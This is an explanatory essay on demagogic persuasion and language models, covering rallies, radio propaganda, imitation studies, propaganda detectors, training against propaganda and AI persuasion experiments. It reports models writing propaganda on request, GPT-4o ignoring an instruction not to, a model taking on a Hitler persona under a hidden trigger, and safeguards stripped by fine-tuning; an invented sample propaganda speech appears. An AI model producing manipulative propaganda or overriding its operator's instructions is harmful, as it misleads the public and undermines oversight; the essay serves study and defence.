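By the time of a presidential election, most voters have heard a great deal about both candidates and have a party they usually support, so one more message adds little. Both sides also campaign, and their efforts can cancel out. These results therefore don't show that people never change their minds. Hitler's campaign was far larger than his rivals', so it was more likely to show a large effect. Surprisingly, its effects were nearly as small as those of a canvasser's visit in an American election.

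### Why some broadcasts did more than rallies

A common explanation is that propaganda needs repetition, control of the channel and a receptive audience, and that a single great speech can do little without them. The historical cases support some parts of this explanation more than others.

The evidence is strongest that demagogic broadcasts persuade audiences who are already receptive. Nazi radio encouraged antisemitic acts in places with a history of antisemitism and backfired elsewhere, and Coughlin did best among his fellow Catholics. Both results compare different audiences for the same broadcasts, so the speaker's skill can't explain them. They also fit Lazarsfeld's finding that a campaign mostly activates people's existing leanings. American political advertising is an exception, since Coppock and colleagues found similar effects on a candidate's supporters and opponents, but those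 effects were too small to differ much.

Control of the channel also seems to matter. When the Nazis took over German radio in 1933, its effect on their vote changed from negative to positive. Hitler's clearest success as a campaigner came in a week when his opponent stayed silent. By March 1933, however, the Nazis also controlled the police and were shifting from winning votes to repression. Repression alone can't explain why they did better in places with good radio reception, since it wasn't confined to those places. But listeners may also have heard the broadcasts as a warning, because the chancellor's men were arresting his opponents. Coughlin's case shows that a speaker can influence listeners without a monopoly on the airwaves, although his regular listeners did hear him for long stretches without a reply.

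The evidence is weakest for repetition. Coughlin spoke every week, and German radio and RTLM reached their listeners repeatedly, whereas a rally lasted one evening. That may be why the broadcasts had more effect, but none of these studies compares people who heard one broadcast with people who heard many. Hitler's speeches allow a rough test, because he spoke in some places several times before the same election. The estimated effect on the Nazi vote was a gain of 0.1 points after one visit, a loss of 1.1 after two and a loss of 2.2 after three or more, and all three estimates are compatible with no effect. Larger crowds didn't produce larger effects either. However, the places he visited most often were unusual. He spoke 37 times in Munich between the elections of July and November 1932, and people there must have made up their minds about him long before.

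### Slower changes in norms

A demagogue might do most of his damage in ways that are harder to count than votes and killings. He can make it respectable to say in public what people used to keep to themselves, or teach a generation of children whom to despise. These effects would hardly show up in an election a few weeks after a speech. Selb and Munzert acknowledge that Hitler's speeches could also have helped the Nazi party raise money, recruit members and look energetic.

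Some long-term evidence supports this reply. Coughlin's effect on voting persisted after he left the air. Places with more exposure to his programme were also more likely to form a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation, and they bought fewer war bonds during the Second World War. People who had only turned against Roosevelt for one election would have had no particular reason to do either. Selb and Munzert also cite Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, who found that propaganda under the Nazi dictatorship had strong and lasting effects on attitudes.

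The reply is harder to apply to Hitler's rallies. If the rallies had built up the movement where he spoke, the local party should have grown faster afterwards. Selb and Munzert estimated party membership and found no systematic difference between visited and unvisited places over the years between elections, though their membership samples were too small to reveal a brief surge after a speech. The lasting effects all come from years of broadcasting, or from a state that also ran the schools and youth organisations. The speeches could still have begun a slow national change in what Germans thought acceptable, but comparing counties can't detect a change that happened in all of them.

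## How a model could learn oratory from speeches

Many speeches by demagogues survive in books, archives and web pages, so language models have probably learned from some of them. The fear that a model could acquire a demagogue's power in this way rests on four premises:

1. The training text contains rhetoric that moved its audiences.
2. Learning to predict the next word teaches a model the patterns of that rhetoric.
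3. A user can get the model to produce those patterns on request.
4. The reproduced patterns affect people as the originals did.

The argument depends on all four. But rejecting it wouldn't show that models are unpersuasive, because they might persuade in ways they didn't learn from orators.

### Famous speeches and effective ones

The training text contains rhetoric, including speeches, sermons and advertising. It also includes books that explain rhetoric, so a model can learn about the three-part list from a manual as well as from speakers who used it.

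Showing that the rhetoric was effective is harder. Archivists usually keep a speech because the speaker or the occasion became important, not because anyone measured its effect on the audience. Selb and Munzert found that Hitler's campaign speeches, which were supposedly powerful oratory, did little for his party's vote. Some of the advertising and preaching must have worked on somebody, but a model that learns from famous speeches learns from a sample that people selected mainly for fame.

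### What a model learns by predicting the next word

During pretraining, a program scores the model's predictions with a number called the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. For a passage of *n* tokens, from w₁ to wₙ, the loss is

loss = −[log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

Each P is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, given all the tokens before it. A token adds nothing to the loss if its P is 1, and a large amount if its P is near 0.

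Suppose the training text includes a speech with the lines "We will repair the bridge. We will repair the school. We will repair the church." Early in training, the model might give the first three words of the last sentence probabilities of 5%, 30% and 1%. Using natural logarithms, those words add

−(log 0.05 + log 0.30 + log 0.01) ≈ 8.8

to the loss. After training on thousands of speeches in which a third sentence opens like the two before it, the model might give the same words 60%, 90% and 50%. They then add only 1.3. Nobody has to tell the model that rhetoricians call this device anaphora, or why speakers use it. Parameters that respond to the repetition make better predictions, so training favours them.

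To write a speech, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Savoy (2025), in *How effective is OpenAI to write speeches for the US president?*, gives the example of "the president of the", which could continue with "United", "Senate" or "Philippines". The program can take the most probable token or draw one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Random draws let the same request produce many different speeches. In the bridge example, training raised the chance of a third "We will repair" from 0.015% to 27%.

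Older systems couldn't learn this pattern because they considered too few words at a time. Kassarnig built one for *Political Speech Generation* (2016) from 2,771 speeches that members of the US Congress gave in 2005, sorted by the speaker's party and vote. The system counted which words followed each five-word sequence and favoured words that suited the topics of the speech so far. It treated the end of a sentence as a word. After the third "We will", its five words of context would be "the", "school", the end of the sentence, "We" and "will", so they would no longer include the earlier "repair". To prevent endless repetition, Kassarnig also made a six-word phrase less likely each time it recurred.

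He reported that the speeches had very good grammar and smooth transitions between sentences. He also tried a neural network, but after about 14 hours of training most of its sentences were ungrammatical, and he abandoned it. Today's language models are also neural networks, and they can take account of many thousands of words, so they can learn patterns that run through a whole speech, such as a closing line that returns to the opening story.

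### What the loss leaves out

The main objection to the argument is that training rewards a model for predicting what speakers said, regardless of how their audiences responded. Suppose two candidates give speeches about repairing a bridge, and one persuades half the audience while most people walk out on the other. If both speeches are in the training text, the loss is calculated the same way for each, and the model gets better at continuing both. When a user later asks for a campaign speech, nothing in this training makes the model more likely to write one like the speech that persuaded people.

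The frequency of a technique in the training text is at best a rough guide to how well it works. Advertisers can drop wording that doesn't sell, and politicians have reason to repeat lines that audiences liked, so successful wording may become more common. But people also copy fashions and bad habits. They may also copy whatever draws applause, and Aristotle distinguished winning applause from persuading.

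Some online discussions show whether an argument persuaded its reader. On the forum r/ChangeMyView, users award a delta, in the same thread as the argument, to someone who has changed their view. A model could learn from these threads which arguments tend to succeed, but studies disagree about whether positive emotional language helps. *The Anatomy of Speech Persuasion* (2025) cites a 2016 analysis of online discussions by Tan and colleagues as evidence that persuasive messages use positive emotional language. It also cites Ta and colleagues (2022), who found that less emotional messages were more likely to persuade, whether the emotion was positive or negative.

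Another difficulty is that a delta comes after the argument that earned it. Reducing the loss therefore trains the model to predict the delta from the argument, which is a different task from writing an argument that will earn one. A user could try to prompt for such an argument by starting with "The following comment changed my mind", but forum threads rarely give the outcome before the argument. In post-training, developers can reward replies for their measured effect, but the model is then no longer learning only by imitating speeches.

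### Whether models can speak like politicians

Language models can imitate public figures well enough to satisfy most readers. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), using 520 answers that 112 people, about half of them politicians, had given on the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. They gave GPT-4 Turbo each question with the opening paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article, and asked it to reply as that person in about 200 words. A representative sample of 948 Britons then judged real and imitated answers without knowing that AI had written some of them.

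People who saw one answer at a time rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers, by 0.66 standard deviations. They also rated them as more coherent and more relevant, by about 1.2 standard deviations each. When people saw both versions side by side, the difference in authenticity shrank to 0.22. People rated real answers as less authentic when the researchers attached the wrong speaker's name, so they weren't simply accepting whatever they read.

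The comparison favoured the model because the panellists had to answer on the spot on national television. They said "I think" and similar phrases far more often than the model did. The model reused more of the words in the question, which may be why its answers seemed so relevant. In about half of the comparisons, people judged that the imitation differed in content from what the person had said, so a convincing imitation can misrepresent a politician's views. Herbold and colleagues did not ask whether any answer had changed people's opinions on the issue.

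Counting words reveals differences that readers may miss. Savoy compared 38 State of the Union addresses by six presidents, from Ronald Reagan to Joe Biden, with 740 imitations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. His prompts named the president and the year, listed possible topics and included the real address.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Real presidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We", "us", "our" | 6.9% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
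| "I", "me", "my" | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| "He" and "she" | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Positive emotion words | 7.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| Negative emotion words | 1.3% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Letters per word | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Words per sentence | 21.6 | 20.0 | 19.5 |

The imitations are consistently cheerful and mention almost no individuals. Stories about one person are hard to tell without "he" or "she", and telling stories helps speakers seem charismatic. The imitations were only about a tenth as long as the real addresses, which may have left little room for stories. Their shortage of negative words would be a more serious fault in an imitation of a demagogue, who depends on fear and resentment.

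The newer GPT-4o came closer than GPT-3.5 to the presidents' word and sentence lengths, but it overused "we" even more. In overall vocabulary, its imitations formed a separate group from all the real presidents, although its imitations of Republicans differed from those of Democrats.

Similar differences appear in French and Italian. Garassino, Brocca and Masia (2025), in *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts*, studied presuppositions, which are claims that a sentence takes for granted. When Giorgia Meloni promised to smash "the Euromonster", she presupposed that it existed. A listener who disagrees has to interrupt her to dispute a claim she never argued for. The researchers took extracts from eight speeches by Meloni, Elly Schlein, Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen, and had ChatGPT-4 write a counterpart to each from its opening lines.

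The generated speeches contained more potentially manipulative presuppositions per thousand words than the real ones, but many came from stock phrases that the model adapted to the politician. In the generated speeches, Le Pen wanted a Europe that "defends its borders", and Schlein wanted to defend an open, multicultural one. The real politicians used presuppositions in more varied ways, and often to attack opponents, which the model rarely did. Schlein, for example, referred to "your inhuman decree". The sample was only 278 presuppositions in 16 short texts, and two of the researchers decided together which ones counted.

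Garassino and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's post-training made the model avoid hostile language. If so, the model may have learned how politicians attack each other even though it doesn't do so in response to an ordinary prompt. Imitation studies can't easily distinguish a technique that a model never learned from one that post-training has suppressed.

### More speeches, or a request for persuasion

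If a model speaks badly because it has learned from too few speeches, training it on more of them should help. For *ParliaBench*, Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025) assembled 447,778 speeches from the British Parliament, about 100 million words, and used most of them to further train five small open models. The original and retrained models wrote a total of 27,560 speeches, which the researchers scored automatically on 14 measures. The retrained models did significantly better than the originals in 45 of 70 comparisons. All five models became better at matching the language typical of the speaker's position on the left–right spectrum.

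Persuasiveness was only part of one measure, another AI model's rating of overall quality from 1 to 10. That rating rose for three of the retrained models and fell for two. The original Qwen2 7B had the highest average, 6.4, which fell to 5.0 after training on real speeches. This is consistent with the objection that imitation teaches a model to speak as members of Parliament do, whether or not they speak well. Half of the speeches were no more than 99 words, and a brief reply on procedure is unlikely to teach a model oratory. But the judge was a small model, and no human checked its ratings, so the scores are weak evidence about persuasion in either direction.

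*The Anatomy of Speech Persuasion* used transcripts of 90 three-minute talks from a French competition for doctoral students. It had GPT-4o write a more persuasive and a less persuasive version of each, then compared the wording of all three. The more persuasive versions added what Aristotle called pathos, with more questions, exclamations, commands and positive emotion words than the originals. They also lost some of the visible signs of logos, with fewer words such as "because" and "therefore".

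Both rewritten versions were harder to read than the originals and used fewer comparisons, fewer storytelling words and less anaphora. The drop in anaphora is surprising because a model like GPT-4o should easily continue a series of parallel sentences, yet it reduced such repetition even when asked to make a talk more persuasive. A model that has learned a pattern may still fail to use it in the right place. Post-training may have taught the model to avoid repetition, which is a fault in most written answers but helps an audience that can't reread a speech.

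The study shows how GPT-4o changes a text when asked to make it more persuasive, but not whether the changes persuade people. No audience judged the new versions, and the program that counted rhetorical devices used simple rules that could miss examples. The researchers argue from psychological theory that emotional, stylistic edits would change opinions less durably than stronger arguments would, but they didn't test this.

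The models in all these imitation studies date from 2024 or earlier, and their makers have since released more capable ones. A current model may well use "she" in a State of the Union address or keep a student's anaphora. The results are better evidence that models can have their own rhetorical habits than of what those habits are now.

### Whether a copy works like the original

None of these studies measured changes in belief, so they don't test whether imitated rhetoric affects people as the original did. It may not, because the effect of a speech can depend on who gives it and where. Coughlin's listeners knew they were hearing a priest. A chatbot that reproduced his sentences perfectly would not have his position as a priest or his weekly audience.

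Researchers could test this more directly by taking a speech that had changed people's views, asking a model to write another with the same facts and rhetorical devices, and comparing the effects of both with that of a plain version of the facts.

### A persona that nobody requested

A model might also adopt a demagogue's style without a user asking for it, as a result of training on something else. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in December 2025 that a model took on the persona of Adolf Hitler after training on individually harmless facts that together matched his biography. According to the summary in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026), the model identified itself as Hitler and expressed extreme views in tests of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with human values. The additional training contained none of those views, so the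 model must have connected the facts with what it had learned about Hitler in pretraining.

Graham and colleagues retested a model of this kind, built on GPT-4.1, by asking it the same questions 20 times each. When they asked who it was, it often said it was the chancellor of Germany or something similar. But when they asked "Who am I?", it was just as likely to say the user was Hitler. They conclude that the model brings up Hitler and Nazi ideas in almost any context, rather than having a coherent Hitler persona.

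The retest weakens the most alarming interpretation of the original result. A demagogue has to keep up one identity and one story, and a model that confuses itself with its audience would struggle to do that. But a single broadcast or post needs only one good sample, and whoever publishes it can discard the absurd ones. The result shows that training on innocuous text can lead a model to take on the persona of a figure from its training data, in this case Hitler, but it doesn't show that the model also gains his skill as an orator.

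### Removing demagogic text

Developers could try to prevent this by filtering demagogic text out of the pretraining data. Filtering by source is feasible, since the developers of the multilingual model TildeOpen removed Russian state propaganda from theirs. Waight and colleagues found that a few thousand state-scripted documents were enough to shift one model's answers. If adding such text makes a model more favourable to a government, leaving it out might well reduce the model's political slant.

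Filtering seems less promising as a way to remove rhetorical skill. Demagogues use metaphor, contrast and repetition, but so did Martin Luther King, and so do advertisers. A filter that removed every text with these techniques would remove much of the world's good writing. If it removed only the demagogues' speeches, the model could still learn the techniques from many other texts. It would lose the demagogues' particular slogans, enemies and accusations, which could still make the filter worthwhile, since those do the most harm.

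A filter also has to detect the text it is meant to remove. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, each training example was harmless by itself, so a program that checked them one at a time would have found nothing to reject. Kowal and colleagues got training data past OpenAI's checks when they removed the safeguards from GPT-4o. Both cases involve training after pretraining, but they show how a determined user might undo a developer's filtering. A user could also paste a demagogue's speech into the prompt and ask for another like it, much as Savoy did with presidential addresses.

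Adding ordinary text is an alternative to removing harmful text. When Graham and colleagues mixed innocuous material into training data with a left- or right-wing slant, the resulting models became as consistent as the model they started from. The same approach did not fix the confusion about Hitler. In one version, the model's additional training was mostly ordinary replies, and it gave Hitler's answers only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, but it still confused itself with the user whenever the trigger was present. In that case, the ordinary data could have made the problem harder to notice without removing it.

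Filtering also has drawbacks. A history student may want to know how Coughlin's broadcasts persuaded listeners, and a content moderator may want a model that recognises an old slogan in a new post. Garassino and colleagues cite research by Kuznetsova and colleagues that tested ChatGPT on false claims about subjects such as the Holocaust. In English, ChatGPT identified them about as accurately as people, but it was much less accurate in Russian and Ukrainian. English makes up far more of the training text, so one plausible explanation is that models need many examples to recognise such material. A model that had never been trained on demagogic writing might be worse at warning people about it.

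Removing propaganda would do the most harm in languages with little text online. In Uyghur, for example, removing the pages of state-controlled outlets would also remove ordinary vocabulary and grammar that a model could learn from. A developer could instead keep the pages and label them as state media, so that the model learned the wording together with its source. Training would still teach the model to predict the propaganda, but would put less pressure on it to treat that wording as the normal way to write Uyghur.

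## Propaganda techniques in the output of models

Developers need a way to recognise propaganda before they can filter it out of training data or check whether a model writes it. Most researchers look for techniques from a list. Such lists became popular in the 1930s as lessons for the American public.

### From seven devices to eighteen

The best-known list comes from the Institute for Propaganda Analysis' *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937), an unsigned article in the institute's bulletin. Sproule (2001), in *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices*, traces it to Clyde Miller, a journalist who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College and ran the institute with money from a department-store owner. Miller named seven devices:

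- Name calling gives an idea or a group a bad label.
- A glittering generality attaches a "virtue word", such as "freedom", to the propagandist's programme.
- Transfer borrows the prestige of something people revere, such as a flag or a cross.
- A testimonial quotes a respected or hated person's verdict.
- Plain folks is the speaker's claim to be an ordinary person like the audience.
- Card stacking selects facts or falsehoods to make the best or worst possible case.
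- Band wagon tells people that everyone in their group is already joining in.

The social scientists Alfred McClung Lee and Elizabeth Briant Lee applied the list to Father Coughlin's radio addresses in the Institute for Propaganda Analysis' *The Fine Art of Propaganda* (1939). They cited his use of the word "democracy" as a glittering generality. Listeners assumed he meant the same thing by it as they did, and were then less suspicious when he offered them a "Corporate State", which the Lees considered anti-democratic. This kind of analysis identifies Coughlin's techniques, but it can't show how many votes he changed.

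The list was easy to teach, and within a few years, according to Sproule, an estimated one million schoolchildren were using the institute's approach. Pupils in the Bronx even wrote a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices". Social scientists were less impressed because the categories overlapped, and experimenters soon found that learning the devices did not reliably stop propaganda from changing people's attitudes. The columnist Max Lerner complained that the institute was turning Americans into amateur detectives who distrusted even honest warnings about the Nazis.

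The Lees partly anticipated Lerner's complaint. They wrote that everyone uses the devices in daily life and that some uses are fair, so a reader who spots a device should set it aside and judge the idea on its merits.

Eighty years later, researchers revived this approach so they could train software. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, compiled eighteen techniques from earlier lists, including slogans, straw men and "whataboutism" (answering criticism with a charge of hypocrisy). They kept only techniques that a reader can judge from the article alone. They left out card stacking because a reader who doesn't know the subject can't tell what an article has omitted.

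The chatbot that gives a voter true but one-sided facts about the flood barrier is stacking the cards, but a detector for the eighteen techniques might find none of them. The Lees thought card stacking was acceptable as long as other speakers could stack the cards the other way, but in a private conversation with a chatbot there may be no other speaker.

Professional annotators marked the techniques in 451 news articles, mostly from outlets that a media-rating website considered propagandistic. They found 7,485 instances, and more than half were loaded language or name-calling. Straw men appeared only 15 times. The work was difficult even for professionals. Before discussing their answers, pairs of annotators scored only 0.30 and 0.34 for agreement on which passages contained a technique, where 1 is perfect agreement. Usually one had missed something the other had seen. Da San Martino and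 colleagues had decided against untrained online workers after finding that people seldom recognise propaganda they agree with.

### Six techniques in one speech

Studies of language models often use only the techniques that are common enough to train a detector on. The table defines six of them. The right-hand column, read from top to bottom, is an invented speech against the flood barrier.

| Technique | What it does | Sentence in the speech |
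|---|---|---|
| Name-calling | Labels the target as something the audience hates, fears or admires | "The concrete fanatics on our council are at it again." |
| Loaded language | Uses words with strong emotional force | "They have hatched a grotesque scheme to wall off the river." |
| Doubt | Questions someone's credibility | "Can people who took two years to mend a bus shelter build a flood barrier?" |
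| Appeal to fear | Makes the alternative frightening | "Once the bills arrive, the shops will close and your children will move away." |
| Flag-waving | Plays on loyalty to a nation or group | "True river folk have never hidden behind a wall." |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | Makes something seem much bigger or smaller than it is | "And the last flood was a puddle." |

"Concrete fanatics" is loaded language as well as name-calling, so the categories still overlap as Miller's did.

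### What models write when asked for propaganda

Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Mistral Small 3. They used a smaller OpenAI model to extract the central claim from each of 1,000 news articles. One claim was that Bahrain was ready to welcome more workers from the Philippines. They asked the three models to write new articles based on such claims.

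The researchers gave the model one prompt for a neutral article and another with instructions to turn the claim into an extreme position, use only the facts that supported it, leave out opposing views and write with passion and urgency. One detector then classified each article as propaganda or not, and six others each checked its sentences for a single technique. The researchers dropped the technique called "doubt" from the analysis because its detector agreed poorly with human annotators.

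| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as propaganda, propaganda prompt | 99% | 77% | 99% |
| Classified as propaganda, neutral prompt | 0% | 14.4% | 24.5% |
| Loaded language, compared with human propaganda | More | More | More |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | More | More | More |
| Flag-waving | About 3 times as much | More | More |
| Appeal to fear | About 4 times as much | No clear difference | About twice as much |
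| Name-calling | About the same | About a third as much | About half as much |

When models imitated politicians, they rarely attacked anyone, perhaps because they had never learned to. But GPT-4o had evidently learned to appeal to fear, since it did so far more than human propagandists when a prompt called for manipulation. It is less clear whether Llama and Mistral had learned name-calling, which they used sparingly even when asked for propaganda.

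The comparison with human writers is less informative than it looks, because the models were following a prompt that called for passion, urgency and bold claims. A human propagandist might write more calmly so that an article passes as ordinary news. The higher counts may therefore reflect how literally the models followed instructions, and a prompt for subtle propaganda could have produced lower ones.

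Some models refused the propaganda prompt, including OpenAI's GPT-4, o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o complied even though it is newer than GPT-4, so a company's newer model is not always more cautious. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a standing instruction not to produce propaganda and then asked for it, the detector still classified 99% of the articles as propaganda.

### Training a model to stop

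Since the instruction failed, Jose and colleagues changed the model itself. They gave Llama 3.1 further training on pairs of articles making the same claim, one neutral and one propagandistic. One article in each pair came from the news collection, and Llama had written the other. They compared three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the neutral articles and makes no use of the propaganda.
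- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the neutral article over the propagandistic one, using a second copy of the model as a reference.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines imitation of the neutral article with a penalty for favouring the propaganda, and needs no second copy.

They then gave each version the original propaganda prompt with 250 new claims.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Classified as propaganda | Techniques per article |
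|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 24.1 |
| After DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| After SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| After ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

ORPO addresses a weakness of plain imitation. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024, *ORPO*) trained a small model only on replies that people had preferred, but the probability of the rejected replies rose too. The two articles about Bahrain show why this can happen. Both mention workers, rights and the Philippines, so a model that learns to write one also becomes more likely to write the other. The imitation loss does not directly lower the probability of the propaganda.

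For each pair of articles, ORPO works as follows:

1. A program calculates the probability *P* that the model gives to each article, averaged over its tokens so that long articles don't count as less likely just for being long.
2. It converts each probability into odds, P / (1 − P). A probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1, and 0.4 gives odds of about 0.67.
3. It calculates a penalty that grows as the propaganda becomes more likely relative to the neutral article:

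 penalty = log(1 + odds of propaganda / odds of neutral article)

4. It adds a fraction of the penalty to the ordinary imitation loss for the neutral article, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total. Hong and colleagues used fractions between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models.

With the probabilities in step 2, the penalty is log(1 + 0.67) ≈ 0.51. If training raises both probabilities by 0.1, to 0.6 for the neutral article and 0.5 for the propaganda, the odds become 1.5 and 1. Their ratio is unchanged, so the penalty stays at 0.51. If the neutral article's probability rises to 0.6 while the propaganda's falls to 0.2, the penalty drops to about 0.15. Training can therefore reduce the penalty only by raising the odds of the neutral article relative to those of the propaganda.

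Human annotators confirmed the result on a sample of 50 articles from the ORPO version. One judged that 49 of them were not propaganda, and another judged that none were. However, the final test used a single prompt, and a user might find another that still produces propaganda. Anyone can also download Llama and retrain it to undo the change. Jose and colleagues didn't test what else the training had suppressed. A charity that asked the retrained model for a passionate appeal on behalf of flood victims might get a neutral news report.

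### How reliable the detectors are

All these figures depend on the detectors. Researchers usually grade a detector by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. The score is low if either precision or recall is low, so a detector can't do well by flagging everything.

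Jose and colleagues' article detector scored 0.98, and their technique detectors averaged 0.82. The researchers had made technique detection easier by asking only whether a sentence contained a technique. When they tried to locate the exact phrase, the score was 0.30. On articles by Llama, the detector for loaded language agreed well with human annotators (0.70 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect), but the one for flag-waving agreed only moderately (0.40 to 0.49). The annotators did not check any articles by GPT-4o or Mistral for techniques, so the comparisons between models depend on the detectors working equally well on all three.

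The detectors often react to a word without regard to its context. They labeled a sentence asking people to pray for "our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving, and a factual report about earthquake risk as an appeal to fear. The first error could distort the comparison with human writers, because some of GPT-4o's apparent flag-waving may be the overuse of "we" and "our" that Savoy found in its imitations of presidents.

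General-purpose language models did much worse at detecting propaganda techniques than a smaller model trained for the task. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could find the six techniques in Da San Martino and colleagues' articles. GPT-4 had the best average F1 score of the three, 0.16, compared with 0.67 for the smaller model, which other researchers had trained.

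| Technique | Best score by a general-purpose model | Specialised detector |
|---|---|---|
| Name-calling | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Loaded language | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Doubt | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Flag-waving | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.11 | 0.60 |

False alarms were a large part of the problem. With one of the prompts, GPT-3.5 found 52% of the exaggerations and minimisations, but only 6% of the passages it flagged were correct. Jose and Greenstadt suggest that some of the apparent errors may have been real instances that the annotators missed, which is plausible given how much the annotators missed at first. The models are old, and current ones may do better. But developers who use a chatbot to check another model's output for propaganda should test it against human judgements before trusting its counts.

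### Whether the articles persuade

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared news articles by foreign propagandists with articles on the same themes by GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. They asked Americans whether they agreed with the claims the propaganda promoted. Jose and colleagues report that 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's articles agreed, compared with 24.4% of a control group.

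The difference is 19.1 percentage points. If everyone in the GPT-3 group read the article, the persuasion rate is 19.1 / (100 − 24.4), or about 25%. That is close to Wang's estimate for Coughlin, but Wang measured votes in an election, while Goldstein and colleagues measured survey answers.

Without human help, GPT-3's articles were less persuasive than the original propaganda. When a person fluent in English improved the prompt, selected the best articles or did both, GPT-3's articles became more persuasive and in some conditions matched the original propaganda. Developers have since released far more capable models, but the result shows that even an early model could write articles that moved opinion. It doesn't show that propaganda techniques were responsible, because the articles also gave readers claims and reasons that the control group may never have come across.

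Other experiments measured whether AI-written text is believable. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) summarises one by Spitale and colleagues, in which 697 people judged true and false tweets written by humans and by GPT-3. They couldn't tell which tweets came from the model. They were slightly better at recognising false tweets written by humans, scoring 0.92 compared with 0.89 for GPT-3's. The difference is too small to suggest that the model was unusually good at deceiving people.

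A propagandist can benefit from AI even if each article is no more persuasive than before. *Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) found evidence that AI tools had increased the number and range of articles on DC Weekly, a state-backed site. One article described Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as a "series of clashes between the two neighboring countries". This is minimisation without emotional language, and a reader who knew nothing about the war would have no reason to notice it.

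AI also makes repetition easier. People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Some campaigns exploit this by posting one message from many accounts, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) examines what happens when a model rewords the message each time. Repetition is on Da San Martino and colleagues' list, but Jose and colleagues had to leave it out because their detectors process one sentence at a time. A detector that analyzes each post separately would also miss repetition across posts.

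### What a count of techniques can show

The main criticism of this research is that counting techniques measures style, not whether anyone changed their mind. Ordinary political speech often uses the same techniques. A councillor who describes her neighbour's drowning, for example, appeals to fear, and her phrase "our town" might count as flag-waving. Jose and colleagues suggest that heavy use of emotional language may explain why AI propaganda persuades, but the experiment they cite, by Goldstein and colleagues, used a different model and didn't vary the techniques.

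One reply is that a count can still be useful for comparing a model with itself. Llama's neutral articles contained between two and three techniques on average, and its propaganda contained about 24. That difference shows that the model complied with the request, and the drop to 1.8 after ORPO training shows that the training changed how it wrote. Both conclusions hold whether or not the articles persuaded anyone. The same count would be poor evidence against a single speech by a politician, because the politician may have good reason to be alarmed.

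Akbulut and colleagues' experiments give better evidence on whether such techniques persuade, although their list of manipulative tactics was different. Telling their model to use the tactics led more people to switch sides on health questions, but made no significant difference on public policy questions.

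## Training and prompting a model to persuade

A developer who wants a persuasive model can measure how much each conversation changes the persuadee's view and use the results to choose what the model says, instead of relying on imitation. This could favour techniques that no famous orator used and drop well-known ones that don't work. Researchers can also prompt the same model to argue with stories, moral appeals or facts, and compare how much each changes people's beliefs.

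Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published the largest comparison of this kind, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in *Science* in December 2025. They ran three experiments with 19 language models and 707 political statements, and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, many of whom took part more than once. Each participant rated a statement before and after a conversation of two to ten rounds with a model that argued for it. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly varied which model each participant talked to, how it was trained and prompted, and whether it had any information about the participant.

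The table shows what each change added to the persuasive effect, in points on the 0–100 scale. Except in the last row, the starting effect is the difference between people who talked to a persuasive model and a control group who did not.

| Change | Starting effect | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in pretraining (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | 7.3 | 0.3 (could be chance) |
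| Adding a reward model to open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Adding a reward model to commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to supply information | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal details about the persuadee | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 |

The paper's abstract states that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. These are increases relative to the starting effect, not the share of persuadees who changed their minds. The 51% matches the gain for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, whose effect rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points with a reward model. The average gain from a reward model across the two open models was closer to a third. The 27% is the increase from 8.3 points with a basic instruction to be persuasive to 10.6 points with an instruction to supply information.

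### Larger models

To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave a range of open models the same general chat training. They measured each model's scale by the number of arithmetic operations in its pretraining. For these models, the fitted line in the first experiment is approximately

effect = 0.4 + 1.83 × log₁₀(operations / 10²¹).

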